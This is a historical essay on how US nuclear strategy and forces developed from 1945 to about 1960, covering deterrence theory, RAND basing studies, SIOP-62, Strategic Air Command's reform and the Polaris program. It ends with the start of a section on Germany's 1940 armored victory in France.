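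In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey argues that countries without nuclear weapons confront countries that have them in disputes where nuclear use would bring the other side little benefit and serious drawbacks, and then try to keep the conflict too limited to make nuclear use worthwhile. Soviet behavior up to the Berlin blockade is one of his cases. Closing roads and railways left it to the United States to start a war, and hardly anyone would have believed a threat to destroy Moscow over a closed road. Avey's explanation fits the events well because it accounts for both Soviet boldness and caution. The small stockpile and Truman's reluctance made American threats even harder to believe.

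### Did the monopoly prevent a war?

Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that without the American bomb, Europe would already have fallen to communism and London would have come under bombardment. The United States had demobilized most of its wartime forces, and its plans for defending Western Europe relied heavily on atomic bombing. The North Atlantic Treaty, signed that April, committed the United States to that defense at a time when the Western armies were weak. On this view, the monopoly gave Western Europe several years to recover.

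The monopoly may not have deterred a Soviet attack, because Stalin may never have intended one. Steury cites a CIA historian who found that the agency's most consistent message in these years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. The Soviet Union was exhausted, and even a war without atomic bombs would have meant fighting the world's largest economy.

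The best evidence that the monopoly restrained Stalin is his behavior after it ended. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea also happened in 1949, so the Soviet bomb was only one of several reasons for his confidence. The monopoly probably did more to discourage new Soviet attacks than to reverse earlier Soviet gains, because it is usually much easier to keep an opponent where it is than to make it retreat in public.

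### When could the arsenal have decided a war?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and within weeks had enough bombs to help end the war against Japan, which was already close to defeat. In early 1947 it had no arsenal it could use against the Soviet Union, because it had few bombs and none were ready to drop. It probably had a usable arsenal by 1948 or 1949, but only in the sense that it could have begun the atomic attacks in its war plans.

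It took longer to build an arsenal that could decide a war. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) gives an early estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The official stockpile was 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951. Even 400 may have been too few, given what the Harmon committee expected from the war plan TROJAN. The stockpile's total explosive power grew from about 4 megatons in 1949 to 35 in 1951 and 2,880 in 1955, after hydrogen bombs had entered service.

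The Soviet Union was slow to build an arsenal after its first test in August 1949. Burr reports that at the end of 1951 it could have delivered only a few atomic bombs, and that large-scale production started only in 1953. The American advantage therefore lasted well beyond the monopoly, and was in some ways greater afterwards. But by the time the United States had the 400 bombs its planners had wanted, it also had to consider that some Soviet bombs might get through in retaliation.

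## How long did nuclear strategy take to develop?

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, began writing a book on nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. The book, published in 1946, argued that the main job of armed forces was now to prevent wars. In December 1960, American commanders approved a plan for winning a nuclear war. The idea of deterrence therefore appeared soon after the bomb, but fifteen years later it still did not determine how the United States planned to use nuclear weapons.

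### Brodie's answer in 1946

Many people in 1945 wondered what use armies and navies would be if a few aircraft could destroy a city. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) offered little hope of defense. Even if fighters and guns shot down nine bombers out of ten, the rest could still destroy cities. Having more bombs than a rival would not bring safety either. If 2,000 bombs were enough to ruin either country's economy, a country with 6,000 would gain little over one with 2,000.

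Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. An aggressor that expected to lose its own cities within hours or days of attacking would find no victory worth the loss. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter it. Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee the ability to hit back. The military had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

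Brodie also wrote that the force this required would be separate from the rest of the country and spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and aircraft underground where possible. Its commander would have the authority to act even if an attack had destroyed the government. But Brodie did not calculate how much of the force would survive an attack. He thought an attacker was unlikely to count on destroying all of it at once, and he expected bombs to be too scarce to use on much besides cities. Retaliation later proved harder than these two assumptions made it look.

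### From the first war plans to massive retaliation

Early American war plans used the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the conventional bombs dropped on Germany and Japan. Planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe and did not think bombing would stop it. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, and later fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in the Second World War.

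Brodie called this sort of planning "pre-atomic thinking" because a country whose cities lay in ruins could not slowly build up a huge army. His criticism was premature in the 1940s. The Soviet Union had few or no bombs, so American factories would probably have survived, and the Harmon committee did not expect American bombs to win a war alone.

The Korean War then showed how expensive it was to resist communist forces with conventional armies, and President Eisenhower wanted a cheaper policy. In January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, by means and in places it chose. This policy, known as massive retaliation, extended the nuclear threat to smaller wars.

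Its weakness was that the Soviet Union could now hit back. An American president who answered a border war with nuclear weapons might lose American cities, so Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that he would use them. The political scientist William Kaufmann made this objection the same year. Western reliance on nuclear weapons nevertheless kept growing until 1960, as Rosenberg said in a talk published by the Naval History and Heritage Command.

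### Counting the bombers that survive

In the summer of 1951 RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began studying how well American bombers could fight after an atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the work. His team published the full results as report R-266, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954).

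They started from an Air Force plan for 1956. The plan called for about 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers that could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away and return. Most would spend peacetime at bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all would move to about 70 overseas bases.

A base close to the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target, which saves fuel, tankers and money, but it also shortens the flight for Soviet bombers attacking the base. Wohlstetter and colleagues considered both distances, along with the distance to supplies and to good entry points through Soviet defenses. They expected most of the American force to suffer serious damage on the ground.

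The obvious remedy, keeping the bombers at home and refueling them in the air, would have cost so much that the Air Force could afford far fewer bombers, and its total striking power would have fallen drastically. The team preferred a third arrangement, in which bombers would fly from the United States and land overseas only briefly to refuel. Better radar warning and faster evacuation would protect them at home.

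Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose that the same budget could buy any of these forces:

| How the bombers operate | Bombers bought | Share that survives a first attack | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From overseas bases | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| From the United States, refueling in the air | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| From the United States, refueling briefly at overseas bases | 700 | 50% | 350 |

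The largest force is less useful than the 700-bomber force because it loses 800 aircraft before they can take off. The force that refuels in the air is the safest, but it leaves the fewest bombers because protection uses most of the budget. The useful measure is the number of bombers bought multiplied by the share that survives.

Buying more unprotected bombers is a poor way to raise that total. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron might cost $16 million. Even with an allowance for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one or better.

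Anyone who wanted to measure American strength therefore had to consider warning time, the layout of the bases, and the number and accuracy of Soviet weapons, as well as the number of American bombs and bombers. In 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine summed up Wohlstetter's point that deterrence depended on what the country would have left after an attack.

The Air Force acted on this fairly quickly. It was already moving toward the preferred system when R-266 came out, and it brought many bombers home during the early 1950s. Two years after R-266, another RAND study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), recommended 50 further measures to help bombers get warning, escape and recover.

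### What does a second strike require?

Most participants in the public debate still assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter attacked this belief in January 1959, when a shorter version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it."

The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is now called second-strike capability. A country with thousands of weapons still lacks it if an enemy can destroy them on the ground or prevent anyone from giving the order to fire. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy targets that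 may be sheltered or evacuated. If 80 percent of the weapons that reached each of the last five hurdles got past it, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets.

The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that, even with the bombers dispersed in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million. The number of weapons therefore mattered more than Brodie had thought in 1946. The country with 6,000 bombs in Brodie's example gains little over a rival with 2,000 if both forces are safe, but much if it can use the extra 4,000 to destroy the rival's bombs.

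Wohlstetter's forecast for the early 1960s was too pessimistic. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missiles, far too few for the attack he feared. But his reasoning about what a deterrent force needs did not depend on that forecast, and it applied as much to the small Soviet force as to the American one.

The economist Thomas Schelling examined how two such forces affect each other. He belonged to the same small circle. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thank him, Brodie and Kaufmann for advice. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated deterrence as a form of bargaining between opponents who both want to avoid war. A threat of certain mutual destruction over a small dispute is hard to believe. A country can more believably raise the risk of a war neither side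 wants and leave the opponent to decide whether to back down. This was one answer to the problem with massive retaliation.

Schelling also showed how a war could start even if neither side wanted it. A homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. To use invented numbers, suppose a country loses 100 if it is attacked first, 20 if it attacks first, and nothing if there is peace. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. If the enemy's forces are well protected, the country might lose 90 by attacking first, because so many weapons would survive to retaliate. The threshold then rises to 90 percent. Each country may therefore benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe.

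### The first integrated war plan

By the late 1950s the Air Force, Navy and Army all had nuclear weapons, and several commands were planning to hit the same targets. In August 1960 Eisenhower approved a single planning staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force. The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect on 1 April 1961.

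*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) gives the scale of the plan. With warning of a Soviet attack, American leaders could strike first with the full force, sending more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. In retaliation, the forces on high alert would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. Fred Kaplan, who wrote *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), found an estimate that the full attack would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Unredacted (2011) reports lower figures of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese dead.

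SIOP-62 solved the coordination problem, and its huge retaliatory force could certainly deter an attack. But its planners also wanted the United States to prevail in a nuclear war. They used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation, so a retaliatory strike might have hit airfields that Soviet bombers had already left. They also designed the plan to be carried out as a whole. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could spare China if China was not fighting. According to Kaplan, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command said he hoped nobody would want to, because it would ruin the plan.

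The planners' demand for near-certainty increased the number of weapons they needed. If each weapon has the same independent chance *p* of destroying a target, then *n* weapons all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability must be 0.1 for a 90 percent chance of success and 0.01 for a 99 percent chance. Because 0.01 is 0.1 squared, 99 percent requires twice as many weapons as 90 percent. A 70 percent chance requires about half as many as 90 percent. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave these ratios to the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, in February 1961.

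The planners also counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. By their standards, a city like Nagasaki needed three 80-kiloton weapons, though a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki itself. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, went to study the plan in November 1960 and briefed him on such excesses. Eisenhower said it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He thought the plan went far beyond what deterrence required, but he had only weeks left in office and did not stop it.

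### Flexible response and assured destruction

President Kennedy's administration wanted options other than surrender and all-out nuclear attack. Under its policy of flexible response, the United States would build stronger conventional forces and prepare smaller nuclear options, such as attacks on military targets that spared cities. The next war plan, SIOP-63, included some of these options and allowed a president to withhold attacks on some targets. The attacks were still so large that one insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". McNamara had been appalled by the first plan, but the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) also describes the revised plan as massively destructive. According to Burr, the structure of the options did not change fundamentally until the late 1970s.

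McNamara also had to decide how many weapons to buy. He judged American forces by what they could still do after a Soviet surprise attack, a standard known as assured destruction. By the late 1960s he thought it was enough if they could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. This standard put a number on Brodie's guarantee of retaliation, and it used RAND's measure of surviving weapons.

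Assured destruction guided weapons purchases much more than targeting. History News Network's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* describes an option from Lyndon Johnson's presidency for retaliating against nuclear forces, conventional forces and cities together, to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. Such a plan could deliver assured destruction, but it also required many weapons for military targets.

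### Why did the plans lag behind the idea?

Strategists took less than fifteen years to think of deterrence. In *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), the historian Lawrence Freedman observes that the debates went in cycles and that writers often presented old ideas as new. Working out how to protect a retaliatory force took longer, but was mostly done by 1954. Plans for using the force changed much more slowly.

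Secrecy explains part of the delay. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1956 that outsiders need not worry about a secret invention upsetting their calculations. A few pages later he doubted that hydrogen bombs could fit on intercontinental missiles. They could, and Wohlstetter thought this invalidated Blackett's calculations. But the planners knew such secrets, and Brodie's ideas were never hidden from them. One copy of the February 1946 draft of *The Absolute Weapon* is marked as the property of General Eisenhower. Secrecy did more harm by keeping the war plans from critics. Senior Navy and Army officers learned many details of the war plan SIOP-62 only a few weeks before its approval.

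Weapons were also changing faster than strategists could plan for them. In February 1954, two months before R-266 appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned or recommended for bombers in the 1950s would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no warning. Hydrogen bombs made long bombing campaigns unnecessary, since one aircraft could do as much damage as many had before. These changes explain why strategists had to keep revising their advice on bases, shelters and warning, but not why the 1960 plan assigned so many weapons to each target.

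Service interests explain that better. Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) puts the growing power of Strategic Air Command at the center of the story. Long target lists justified more bombers and missiles, which let planners strike more targets. Eisenhower came to see the war plan as a source of ever-larger demands for weapons. The Air Force argued that its computers made Strategic Air Command the natural place to write the plan, but a Navy inquiry found that the computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work. A smaller plan aimed at cities suited the Navy's own interests, because its Polaris submarines were hard to find but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy well-protected military targets.

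The Air Force also had a serious argument for a large plan. Brodie had asked how to prevent a nuclear war, while the planners had to say what the United States would do if one began. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought prevailing was so important that any mistake "should be on the safe side". A country ready to win a nuclear war might also frighten an enemy more than one that could only retaliate. This reasoning can justify a large force, but it is a poor defense of bombing China in a war it had not joined.

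All these disagreements were harder to settle because nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how such a war might start. Planners relied on the bombing campaigns of the Second World War and on blast damage, which they could calculate more easily than fire damage. The world's armies had learned about tanks from the fall of France, but nuclear planners had no comparable battle to learn from, so a bad plan could last as long as a powerful service defended it.

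## What organizations did nuclear forces need?

The Army Air Forces created Strategic Air Command (SAC) in March 1946 to attack targets anywhere in the world, with atomic bombs if necessary. American war plans depended on SAC from that year onward, though for its first two and a half years it could barely have carried out an atomic attack. In 1960 the Navy's Polaris submarines, which could hide their missiles at sea, began serving alongside SAC.

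### Strategic Air Command from 1946 to 1948

SAC started with about 100,000 people and 1,300 aircraft, according to the command's official history, *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1976* (Hopkins, 1976). By December 1946, demobilization had left it with 37,092 people and 279 aircraft, including 148 B-29s. Three of its nine bomb groups had no aircraft.

Mechanics were even scarcer than bombers. In *Bomber* (2012), a history that the Air Force commissioned, Meilinger reports that the number of qualified mechanics in the Army Air Forces fell from 350,000 to 30,000 in the year after Japan's surrender. One bomb group had 17 maintenance men instead of 473. At the end of 1946, only about 42 percent of SAC's aircraft were fit to fly. In May 1947, SAC tried to send 180 bombers over New York in a practice attack, but only 101 arrived. It did worse over Chicago in August.

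Few of these bombers could carry an atomic bomb. The necessary changes cost only $32,500 per aircraft, but they were so secret that mechanics needed clearances from the Atomic Energy Commission, which could take six months. By March 1947 the commission had approved 124 clearances, and more than 3,200 were waiting. By spring 1948 SAC had only 35 modified bombers. Nobody told the manufacturer of the B-45, a new jet bomber, how big the bomb was, and the first aircraft it delivered could not hold it.

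SAC had six trained atomic crews in January 1948. Each bomb took a team of 39 people two days to assemble. When the Berlin crisis began that spring, the only trained assembly team was in the Pacific, preparing for bomb tests. Meilinger writes that the first bomb would have taken about five days to reach the 509th, SAC's only atomic group, and that the United States would probably have struggled to assemble 20 bombs in a month.

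Training made matters worse. General George Kenney, SAC's first commander, was often away, and his deputy, Clements McMullen, largely ran the command. McMullen wanted every pilot to learn navigation, bombing, radar and engineering too, so that a squadron short of bombardiers could use a spare pilot. The course would take the average pilot four years. Crews spent so much time learning other jobs that they lost their skill at their own, and SAC's history for 1947 concluded that the scheme "almost destroyed all proficiency". To keep bombing scores up, commanders had crews bomb from 15,000 feet, well below combat height, or aim at reflectors that were easy to find on radar.

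In 1948 Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to fly with the crews. After ten weeks Lindbergh reported that the average SAC pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. Vandenberg dismissed Kenney on 21 September and ended the cross-training the same day. General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, took command on 19 October.

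Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command* is much more favorable to Kenney, crediting him with working vigorously and competently to build an effective force. He did not cause the shortage of mechanics or the backlog of clearances. But Meilinger holds him responsible for the training, which he could have changed without more money, and Lindbergh's report supports that judgment.

### The Dayton exercise

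In January 1949 LeMay ordered all of SAC to make a practice attack on Wright Field, near Dayton, Ohio. Crews would fly at about 30,000 feet and find their targets by radar. They had to aim at real industrial and military sites, which are much harder than reflectors to pick out from the other echoes on a radar screen.

The average bombing error was 10,900 feet, or about two miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombing With the Beam*. LeMay later claimed that not one aircraft had completed the mission as briefed, and called it "just about the darkest night in American military aviation history". According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the official SAC history is less damning but still records serious failures. In one group, 15 of the new B-36 bombers were supposed to take part, but six turned back or never took off, and three more could not "drop" because their radar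 failed. Thunderstorms made the flight harder, and LeMay recalled that cabin pressure and oxygen systems had failed at altitudes that neither crews nor aircraft were used to.

The Hiroshima bomb destroyed nearly everything within a mile, but a bomb of that size would have left most targets standing if it fell two miles away. If misses scatter evenly in all directions in a bell-shaped pattern, and the average miss is *m*, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance *r* of its target is 1 − exp(−π*r*²/4*m*²). About 17 percent of bombs would land within a mile with the Dayton average, compared with about 91 percent with the 3,000-foot average that the Harmon committee assumed.

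Counting the aircraft that never dropped a bomb makes the result worse. Only six of 15 B-36s completed their runs. If those six had bombed with average Dayton accuracy, only about one of the 15 would have put a bomb within a mile of its target. The B-36s were probably an unfair sample, because the model was new and did not become fully operational until 1951. But a war in 1949 would have included the same aircraft and weather.

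LeMay probably wanted the Dayton exercise to go badly. He had just taken over a force whose crews had been scoring well in easy conditions, and he needed to convince them that they were not ready. Still, the exercise was much closer to the mission in the war plans than the practice runs had been.

### What LeMay changed

The Air Force had begun fixing some of SAC's problems before LeMay arrived. Kenney held SAC's first bombing competition in June 1948. Vandenberg asked for 82 more modified bombers that July, and by January 1949 SAC had more than 120, along with six assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare. LeMay's main contribution was to turn aircraft, crews and bombs into a force that practiced the same mission constantly.

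LeMay started with the crews. In 1949 SAC opened a school to train its best crews, using a system from the Second World War, and adopted Lindbergh's advice to keep the same men flying together. LeMay also made the bombing competition annual. In December 1949 he won permission to promote 237 lieutenants to captain on the spot, and he later extended the scheme to other ranks. An entire crew could lose these promotions if its standards slipped, so each man had a reason to care about the others' work. SAC also wrote standard procedures for each job and sent inspectors to check that crews followed them.

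LeMay believed he could not keep skilled people through pay alone. He pressed for family housing and replaced open barracks with two-man rooms. About half of the airmen whose terms ended in 1949 re-enlisted, a rate Hopkins considers exceptionally high for men who moved so often and lived in such poor housing.

Bomber crews came to practice radar bombing routinely over American cities. As a bomber approached its target, it sent out a steady tone, which stopped when the crew would have dropped the bomb. Equipment on the ground then calculated where the bomb would have landed. LeMay later wrote that his crews had "bombed" San Francisco more than 600 times in one month. Cities were useful targets because they looked on radar much as Soviet cities would, unlike a reflector in open country.

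Hydrogen bombs later solved part of the problem that LeMay had set out to solve by training, because they made accuracy less important. Time magazine followed a crew that scored almost a direct hit on a practice run, but it noted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy the target even if it missed by three miles. By that standard, the average bomb at Dayton would have been close enough.

SAC took longer to acquire tankers and overseas bases. It had no tankers until late 1948, when it began to receive B-29s converted to refuel other aircraft in flight through a hose. In early 1949 a B-50, an improved B-29, flew around the world nonstop, refueling in the air four times. The flight showed that SAC could reach distant targets with one carefully supported aircraft, but SAC was still far from having a fleet that could do this in wartime. By the end of 1951 it also had 11 overseas bases.

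Hopkins gives the following year-end figures. The bomber column leaves out reconnaissance aircraft.

| Year | People | Bombers | Tankers | Bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 37,092 | 148 | 0 | 18 |
| 1948 | 51,965 | 556 | First deliveries | 21 |
| 1949 | 71,490 | 525 | 67 | 17 |
| 1951 | 144,525 | 669 | 208 | 33 |

SAC's bomber fleet grew by only a fifth between 1948 and 1951, while its personnel nearly tripled. Most of the expansion therefore went into the crews, mechanics, tankers and bases needed to make the bombers usable. LeMay deserves only part of the credit, because the Air Force gave SAC first call on people and equipment in 1949 and the Korean War loosened the defense budget the following year. The war also led to a change in the custody of atomic bombs. Truman had refused to let the military hold them in 1948, so SAC would have had to collect its weapons from a civilian agency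 before it could fight.

When LeMay left SAC in 1957, it had nearly 224,000 people, about 2,000 bombers and 800 tankers, according to the foreword to Meilinger's book. By the end of the decade SAC received about a third of the Air Force's budget, and the Air Force received nearly half of the Defense Department's, so SAC accounted for roughly a sixth of American defense spending.

Even this force was vulnerable to a Soviet attack while its aircraft were on the ground, as Wohlstetter had warned. SAC responded with a ground alert, in which crews stood by armed aircraft so that they could take off at once. It aimed to keep a third of its aircraft in this state, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs today's American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. SAC began ground alert in October 1957 and reached the goal in May 1960. This required enough crews to work in shifts, housing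 beside the runways and mechanics who could keep loaded aircraft ready. In 1946 SAC could not get even half of its aircraft into flying condition. By 1960 it met a far stricter standard, keeping a third of a much larger fleet ready to take off within about 15 minutes.

### How the Navy built Polaris

The Navy needed a new weapon as well as an organization to use it. In November 1955 it set up the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn to put a ballistic missile at sea. The project soon became Polaris, a missile with a range of more than a thousand miles that a submarine could fire while submerged, which many people thought was impossible.

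The Navy would normally have divided Polaris among the separate bureaus responsible for ships, weapons and anything that flew, which were already rivals for missile work. Raborn's office was outside these bureaus, had its own money and reported directly to the secretary of the Navy. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's top officer, let Raborn choose his own small staff and ordered the rest of the service to help him. Raborn's authority did not extend to the submarines' nuclear reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover continued to control.

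The office needed protection because many naval officers did not want Polaris. The missile could take money from aircraft carriers and attack submarines, and it belonged to a mission that the Air Force considered its own. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, describes how supporters presented Polaris as different from every competing missile, brought possible critics into the program, and avoided demanding so much at once that their opponents would unite. They also promoted their management methods as new and superior.

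At first the Navy had to work with the Army on Jupiter, a large missile whose liquid fuel was dangerous in a submarine. Even a solid-fuel version would have been so big that one submarine could carry only about four. In the summer of 1956, weapons scientists predicted that they could build a much lighter warhead within several years. A lighter warhead could fly on a smaller missile, so a submarine could carry 16. The Navy left Jupiter that December and designed a smaller missile, Polaris, around the predicted warhead.

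Teams then developed the main parts at the same time. Lockheed developed the missile, the Livermore laboratory designed the warhead, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on guidance. Other teams built the launching tubes and the navigation equipment that tracked the submarine's position, because an error in that position would make the missile miss even if its guidance was perfect. The office had to settle the missile's size and the connections between the parts early, since a late change to one part could force several teams to start again. But finishing each part before starting the next would have added years.

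The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 increased the pressure to field a missile early. The Navy had wanted one with a range of 1,500 nautical miles by the early or middle 1960s. It accepted 1,200 for the first version so that it could have a missile in 1960, and left the longer range to a second version. The Navy also saved time by having shipbuilders lengthen an attack submarine they had already started, adding about 130 feet for the missile tubes. This submarine became the USS *George Washington*.

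On 20 July 1960 the submarine *George Washington* fired two Polaris missiles from under water off Florida. On 15 November it left on the first patrol with 16 missiles. Because of the missiles' limited range, submarines had to patrol fairly close to the Soviet Union, so the Navy opened a forward base in Scotland in 1961 to spare them long journeys across the Atlantic. The Navy also needed powerful radio stations to send launch orders to submerged submarines.

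Each submarine had two complete crews, called Blue and Gold, because its reactor could run for years but its crew needed rest and training ashore. Suppose a patrol lasts 60 days and a refit takes 30. With a second crew waiting, the submarine can spend two thirds of its time at sea. With a single crew that needs as many days ashore as at sea, it can spend only half. In a fleet of 41 boats, second crews would keep about 27 at sea instead of about 20, before allowing for long overhauls, so training more people gave the Navy the equivalent of several more submarines.

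The fleet reached 41 submarines with 656 missile tubes in 1967, but the rush to deploy may have left a serious weakness. In the 1960s, weapons engineers found a fault in a safety device in the Polaris warhead that would probably have stopped a large share of the warheads from exploding. They had to correct it while the submarines were on patrol. The missiles could still deter Soviet leaders, who did not know about the fault. However, judging a new force by the date of its first patrol can make it look more dependable than it is.

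### Did PERT manage the program or protect it?

Polaris made the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, famous. PERT is a method for scheduling large projects. Planners draw a network of all the tasks and mark which ones must finish before others can start. For each task they collect three estimates of its duration: an optimistic one (*a*), the most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*). The task's expected time is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The chain of tasks with the longest total expected time sets the earliest finishing date.

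If the estimates for a guidance system are 10, 14 and 24 months, its expected time is 15 months. If the estimates for a warhead are 12, 13 and 14 months, its expected time is 13. When a test needs both, the guidance system sets the date, and spending more to speed up the warhead will not make the test happen sooner. This kind of method could be valuable for a program with an estimated 250,000 components, the number Booz Allen's *How PERT Transformed Project Management* gives to explain why the Navy needed it. Booz Allen helped create PERT and has an interest in its reputation.

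Sapolsky found that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, but its reputation was extremely useful, and the Special Projects Office encouraged that reputation. Computers and colorful charts convinced outsiders that Raborn's team had unusual control over a risky program. Sapolsky writes that it did not matter whether parts of the system worked "or even existed", provided that the right people believed in them for long enough (quoted in Laufer 2014). The office won money and priority, and financial officials and auditors mostly left it alone.

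The Project Management Institute's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* includes the memories of people working on projects for the Air Force, the Navy's competitor, who heard about the Navy's new tool, PERT, and toured the program in Washington. In *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, Engwall (2012) returned to Sapolsky's study after 40 years because he thought it deserved more credit. Managers had spread PERT widely without asking whether the missile had been built because of it.

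Organization mattered to Polaris, and Sapolsky's finding is consistent with that. PERT helped the program by protecting the people doing the work, even if it did little to schedule them. Another armed force would have gained more from copying Raborn's independence than from copying the PERT charts.

### How much of the fifteen years was organization?

In August 1945 one specially trained group dropped two atomic bombs on a country that could barely defend itself. The United States did not have a force that could dependably retaliate after a surprise attack until about 1960, when Strategic Air Command reached its alert goal and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol. The nuclear model fits the 1945 bombings much better than it fits the development of this retaliatory force.

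Organization explains only part of the delay. Nobody could have built Polaris in 1946, because solid-fuel missiles of that range and warheads light enough for them did not exist. SAC also had little need for a ground alert while the Soviet Union lacked the bombs and aircraft for a surprise attack. Even a perfectly organized postwar government would have had to wait for some of this technology, and might sensibly have postponed some of the expense.

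SAC's first years are better evidence against the nuclear model, because being first to build the bomb did not make the United States organize its nuclear forces any faster. It had the bomb, suitable bombers and no nuclear rival, but it lacked mechanics, trained crews and people who could assemble the weapons. Modifying 100 more bombers would have cost only $3.25 million, at $32,500 each. Much of the problem was administrative, and it was fairly quick to fix once the Air Force gave SAC priority. Within about three years of LeMay's arrival, SAC was a much larger and better-trained force.

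A defender of the nuclear model can reply that the bomb affected other countries long before Strategic Air Command was ready. It helped bring about Japan's surrender, and it seems to have made Stalin more careful about starting a war, since no Soviet leader could safely assume that every American bomber would miss.

This reply is right about the bomb's early influence, but relying on that influence in a crisis was risky. If the Berlin blockade had led to war in 1948, American leaders would have had to fight with the crews and assembly teams they had. They could keep those forces' weakness secret for a long time. According to History on the Net, the records of the Dayton exercise were still classified in 1964, when LeMay asked to see them for his memoirs.

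## Why did German armor win in France in 1940?

Germany attacked France, Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. Three days later German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, and by 20 May German tanks had reached the English Channel and trapped the best Allied armies in Belgium and northern France. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Germans had fewer tanks than the Allies, and most of theirs were worse. The explanation must therefore be how the Germans used their tanks, where the Allies had put their forces, or luck.

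### What each side had

The Allied tank total in this table comes from the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whose count appears on the history blog Chris Intel Corner (2013). The German total, which leaves out command vehicles, comes from Doughty's *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974).

| | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204: 3,254 French, 640 British (330 still on the way), about 270 Belgian, 40 Dutch armored vehicles |
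| Common light tanks | Panzer I: two machine guns; Panzer II: 20 mm gun | Renault R35: 37 mm gun, about 40 mm of armor |
| Stronger tanks | Panzer III: 37 mm gun; Panzer IV: short 75 mm gun; both about 30 mm of armor | French Char B1 bis: 47 mm and 75 mm guns, 60 mm of armor; British Matilda II: 40 mm gun, about 75 mm of armor |
| Radios | In nearly every tank, though many could only receive | Often only in French commanders' tanks |
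| Armored divisions | 10 | France: 3 armored and 3 mechanized, plus 27 separate tank battalions; Britain: 1, still arriving |

Tank totals vary with the vehicles a historian includes. Doughty found that France and Germany had about the same number, but adding the British tanks puts Germany behind on his count too. About three fifths of the German tanks were Panzer I and II light tanks. Armorama's *German Tanks in France 1940* notes that the better medium tanks were fairly scarce.

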